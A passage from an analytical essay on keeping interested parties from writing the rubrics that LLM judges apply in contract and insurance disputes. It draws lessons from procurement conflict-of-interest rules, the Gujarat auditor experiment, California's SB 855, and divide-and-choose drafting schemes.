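The rule may soon move. It was still in subpart 9.5 of the official text dated March 2026, but the government is rewriting the entire regulation. A January 2025 proposal in the Federal Register (2025) would move the conflict rules to a new subpart 3.12 and formally define biased ground rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Proposes Wholesale Revamp of Organizational Conflict of Interest Rules*. The interim rewrite of Part 3 left that proposal out, and the Department of Commerce (2025) told its buyers that later policy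 would deal with it. Military buyers have had to use a revised Part 9 since 17 February 2026, under the Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 9*. On 18 September 2026 the government proposed permanent new versions of many parts, including Part 9, according to Wiley's *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026).

As of late October 2026, no federal acquisition rule governed how agencies may use AI to evaluate bids, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026). A company that wrote an agency's scoring prompt and then bid for the contract might argue that a prompt is neither a specification nor a work statement. It would probably lose, because under FAR subpart 9.5 officials should look for conflicts that its rules don't expressly cover. The subpart also gives a very similar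 example, in which a contractor that helps a regulator build a system for evaluating licence applications should not advise any applicant during that work or for a reasonable time afterwards.

Barring rubric writers from being judged under their own rubric would suit AI benchmarks well. A company could write the rubric or enter its model, but not both. This works less well in a two-party dispute, because nobody can exclude a general contractor from a claim against it. The only option there is to have someone other than the contractor write the rubric.

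### The Gujarat experiment

The procurement rule rests on a plausible theory about incentives. Better evidence that separating roles changes behaviour comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. Since 1996, the state had required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who measured its emissions three times a year and reported to the state regulator.

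The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, could strike off those that filed false reports, and barred audit firms from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row. Despite these safeguards, some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements. Control plants that reported a payment paid an average of about $480 for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800 to carry out.

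Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement on 473 plants. They randomly put about half of the plants into a treatment group and left the rest under the old system. For the treatment group they made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
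- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

Towards the end, the engineers also made unannounced checks at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of those plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found 59% above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

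The four changes together cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when it audited a plant under the new system than under the old one, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the improvement.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at treatment plants than at comparison plants. A few extremely dirty comparison plants account for part of that gap, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when Duflo and colleagues cap the most extreme readings, though they think those readings were genuine. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the cuts came mostly from the dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties.

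The experiment can't show how much each change contributed because the sample was too small to test them separately. Duflo and colleagues argue that some would fail alone. For example, random checks give an auditor only a weak reason to be honest if a reputation for leniency still wins clients. Reported pollution at treatment plants jumped when the bonuses for accuracy began, which is some evidence that the bonuses helped, but this was a before-and-after comparison, not a randomized one.

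Gujarat's regulator made random assignment permanent in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. National rules issued by India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) also require it, and they bar auditors from checking a project whose environmental impact assessment they wrote. But the rules leave fees to later guidelines, and one clause still refers to audits that the project's own developer assigns. If that clause lets a company pick its auditor, the company would regain much of the control over auditing that the experiment removed. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* also criticises the rules for gaps in transparency and in who holds authority.

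### From auditors to rubric authors

Random assignment and central payment would be easy to apply to rubrics. An arbitration body could keep a roster of qualified authors, draw one at random for each type of contract, and pay a flat fee funded by a small charge on every case. Authors could not win work by favoring contractors. The fee would have to cover the full cost of the work, or authors would reuse old rubrics under new titles. Duflo and colleagues used money raised for their study, so their results don't show whether an industry would accept such a charge.

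The repeat measurements are harder to copy. An engineer can measure a chimney's smoke again to check whether the auditor lied, because the amount of dust in it doesn't depend on who measures it. The legal limit was also fixed, and neither the auditors nor the plants had written it. Writing a rubric is like setting that limit, and a plant that could set its own limit wouldn't have needed a dishonest auditor.

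Nobody can measure whether "ordered" should include a spoken instruction. The closest thing to repeating a measurement is for an auditor to compare the rubric's verdicts with those from an independent rubric and have a panel of trusted people settle the cases where they differ. A bonus for matching the panel's answers might make rubric authors more careful, but it would also reward them for guessing what the panel thinks, so a biased panel would pass its bias on to every author.

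Plants in the experiment cleaned up partly because the regulator could fine them or cut off their electricity once it had accurate reports. Similarly, an independently written rubric will make little difference if the contractor can ignore the verdicts or edit the rubric afterwards.

### California's mental-health law

California no longer lets state-regulated health insurers write their own rubric for deciding which level of care a mental-health or addiction patient needs. After the trial ruling against United Behavioral Health, the legislature passed SB 855, which since January 2021 has required these insurers to use criteria from the non-profit professional association for the relevant clinical specialty. The law also requires them to cover medically necessary treatment for all mental-health and addiction conditions, and bars them from limiting it to short-term or acute care.

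Manatt's *CA Approves New Parity Law Expanding Coverage Obligations for Mental Health* quotes the requirement to use the "most recent versions" of those criteria, so an insurer can't keep using an old edition that suits it better. Haynes Boone's *California Expands Mental Health Parity Requirements* (2020) says the law also voids clauses that let a health plan interpret its own terms in ways inconsistent with state law, but notes that federal benefits law might override this for some plans. SB 855 therefore keeps the insurers that pay claims from writing the criteria and, to some extent, from interpreting them.

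Insurers still apply the criteria, so they can read them narrowly. Regulations that the state proposed in 2023 tried to prevent this. The California Senate's *Compliance with California's Mental Health Parity Law (SB 855)* (2023) explains that an insurer would have to use the association's own assessment tool or get the association to certify its internal procedure. The equivalent for an LLM judge would be to require the association to approve the prompt as well as the criteria, since a prompt can include the criteria faithfully and still tell the model to reject anything uncertain.

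It is unclear whether the law has reduced denials, and there appears to be no published before-and-after figure. The available evidence is discouraging but weak. A later bill, the California Legislature's *SB 999*, states that insurers often deny residential treatment through overly restrictive decisions. At a hearing published by CalMatters, Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 855, complained of long delays when patients asked for an urgent outside review of a denial. In 2022, standard outside reviews took 24.3 days for mental-health cases and 18.3 for medical ones, according to the California Senate. But those figures measure how long appeals take, and appeals could be slow whether denials rose or fell.

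Another bill, SB 363, proposed requiring insurers to report denials by diagnosis and regulators to publish an analysis starting in 2028, according to a California Legislature summary. With this data, researchers could compare plans covered by SB 855 with self-funded employer plans, which state insurance law generally can't regulate. If denials fell after January 2021 only in the plans SB 855 covers, the law would be the most likely reason. Researchers would also need to count requests, because doctors who expect a denial may not make one.

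### Do clinicians have a stake too?

An insurer could object that SB 855 replaces one interested author with another. The associations' members earn their living by treating patients, and generous criteria mean more patients. The American Medical Association's *AMA applauds California's groundbreaking mental health reform law* (2020) praised the law for relying on health professionals' guidelines "and not financial considerations", a description that leaves out the professionals' own financial interest.

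The objection has some force. A professional association may include rivals, such as clinics and residential centres that compete for the same patients, but they may all be happy for insurers to pay for more treatment. Adding a second clinician to the drafting committee doesn't remove that shared interest, just as adding a second prosecutor needn't help the judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's courtroom example.

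Still, the insurer's stake is larger and more direct than the profession's. An insurer that refuses a $30,000 stay keeps $30,000, while a psychiatrist who helps to write national criteria will probably never treat that patient. The accepted standards that the trial court identified, and that the legislature relied on, favour more intensive care when the right level is unclear, but they also call for the least intensive setting that is safe and just as effective. A purely self-interested profession would presumably have left out that second requirement.

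The reply is weakest on cost. Clinicians know whether a treatment works, but they have no special knowledge of how much other people should pay in premiums for a small chance of benefit. Legislators or an employer's staff could decide that openly, by excluding a treatment from the plan, instead of leaving insurers or doctors to settle it through how they define medical necessity.

### Drafting without a neutral author

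If there is no association, or neither side trusts the one that exists, the parties can try to restrain each other.

The obvious method is for both sides to draft the rubric together, with each able to veto any clause. How well a veto protects a party depends on what happens if they can't agree. Under a contract that makes no claim payable until both sides approve a rubric, the general contractor can refuse every draft and keep the $18,000. If unresolved claims go to an ordinary arbitrator at the contractor's expense, the contractor has a reason to agree. Joint drafting also requires both parties to have the resources to argue over definitions. A patient can't negotiate with her insurer, although a patients' organisation might do so for everyone.

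Alternatively, each side could write a complete rubric and toss a coin to decide which one is used. This is fair on average, but it doesn't encourage moderation. Suppose 40 out of 100 claims would succeed under the contractor's draft and 80 under the subcontractor's, so the expected number is 60. If the contractor hardens its draft so that only 30 would succeed, the expected number falls by 5, whatever the subcontractor has written. The subcontractor has the same reason to make her draft more generous, so the toss would end up being between two extreme rubrics.

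The draw is more useful as a fallback for when joint drafting fails, because two parties who dislike risk would probably rather agree on a rubric that pays about 60 claims than gamble on one that pays 30 or 90. Alternatively, an outsider could pick the more reasonable of the two drafts, so each side would risk losing if it wrote an extreme one. This brings back a third party, but one who only has to compare two texts.

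Another approach is to settle the rubric before anyone knows which side they will be on. The philosopher John Rawls proposed that people choose principles of justice this way, behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their own place in society. Some businesses are already close to this position. An electrical company, for example, may claim extra payment from a general contractor on one job and face similar claims from its own subcontractors on the next.

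Suppose a strict rule moves $1,000 per dispute from claimants to payers. On average, a company that expects to be the payer in half of its disputes gains nothing, one that pays in 60% of them gains $200 per dispute (0.6 × $1,000 − 0.4 × $1,000), and one that pays in 95% gains $900. So this method could work for a trade body whose members regularly take both sides, but it doesn't help in insurance, where the company always knows which side it will be on. The conduit rubric also predated the dispute, but both parties could guess who would be asking for money.

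### One side divides, the other chooses

Letting the other party choose from a menu doesn't restrain the drafter if the drafter can write every option. A contractor could offer a choice between pass marks of 70 and 71. Every option has to require the drafter to give something up, as when one child cuts a cake and the other picks a slice.

Suppose the contractor and the subcontractor disagree about four clauses, each affecting different claims. Over the life of their contract, accepting spoken orders would be worth $54,000 to the subcontractor, excusing late notice $27,000, admitting emails as evidence $18,000, and leaving unassessable criteria out of the score $9,000. If the contractor writes all four clauses in its own favor, it saves $108,000.

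Suppose instead that the contractor must sort the clauses into two packages. The subcontractor picks one package and gets its clauses written her way, and the contractor gets the same for the other package.

| Package A | Package B | Subcontractor picks | Contractor saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four clauses ($108,000) | Nothing | A | $0 |
| Spoken orders, late notice ($81,000) | Emails, unassessable criteria ($27,000) | A | $27,000 |
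| Spoken orders, unassessable criteria ($63,000) | Late notice, emails ($45,000) | A | $45,000 |
| Spoken orders ($54,000) | The other three ($54,000) | Either | $54,000 |

The subcontractor will take the better package, so the contractor does best by making the packages equal. Any imbalance it creates costs it money, whereas it profited from every tilt in its favour when it wrote the rubric alone.

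The method also lets a party keep a rule it wants for honest reasons. Suppose requiring signed orders is worth $80,000 to the contractor because it also deters invented claims. The contractor can offer the equal split in the last row, add a small payment to the second package so that the subcontractor prefers it, and keep the rule it values most. The subcontractor still gets half of what was at stake for her.

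Having one side draft the packages and the other choose works badly when only the drafter knows what the clauses are worth. Suppose the subcontractor wrongly believes that the clause on late notice is worth $60,000. If the contractor offers the packages in the third row, she will value the one with late notice and emails at $78,000 and choose it. She actually gets $45,000, and the contractor saves $63,000. A large company can work out each clause's value by running an LLM judge over its old claims, so it should have to share those results, or the files, before the other side chooses.

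### What separation costs

The most obvious loss from excluding interested parties is their expertise. General contractors know how site instructions work in practice, and insurers know which claims people tend to inflate. An outsider might write a rubric that accepts any spoken order without realizing how easy those are to invent. The procurement rules partly address this by letting companies supply information under government supervision without controlling the text. A rubric's author could likewise take written comments from both sides and publish them.

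An independent rubric also takes time and money. If one costs $30,000, it makes no sense for a single $18,000 claim, but it adds only $30 to each of 1,000 claims. That favours standard rubrics for common disputes, though a mistake in one then affects every dispute it covers. Using the law to change who writes the rubric can be slow. SB 855 took effect in January 2021, and the state was still starting work on its detailed regulations in October 2023.

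If both sides must agree on the rubric, deadlock usually benefits whoever already holds the money. A deadline helps only if there is a reasonable fallback when it passes, such as an award under last year's rubric or a referral to a human arbitrator.

The new author can also be captured. If an association charges insurers to certify their procedures, the companies it is supposed to restrain will be paying it, much as bond issuers pay credit-rating agencies. Requiring insurers to use the association for the relevant specialty limits shopping around, but a large insurer could still press for easier terms. Rotating authors may not be enough, since Gujarat's three-year limit on auditors didn't stop the false reports. Flat fees and random assignment should protect better, as should a waiting period before authors may work for companies affected by verdicts under their rubrics.
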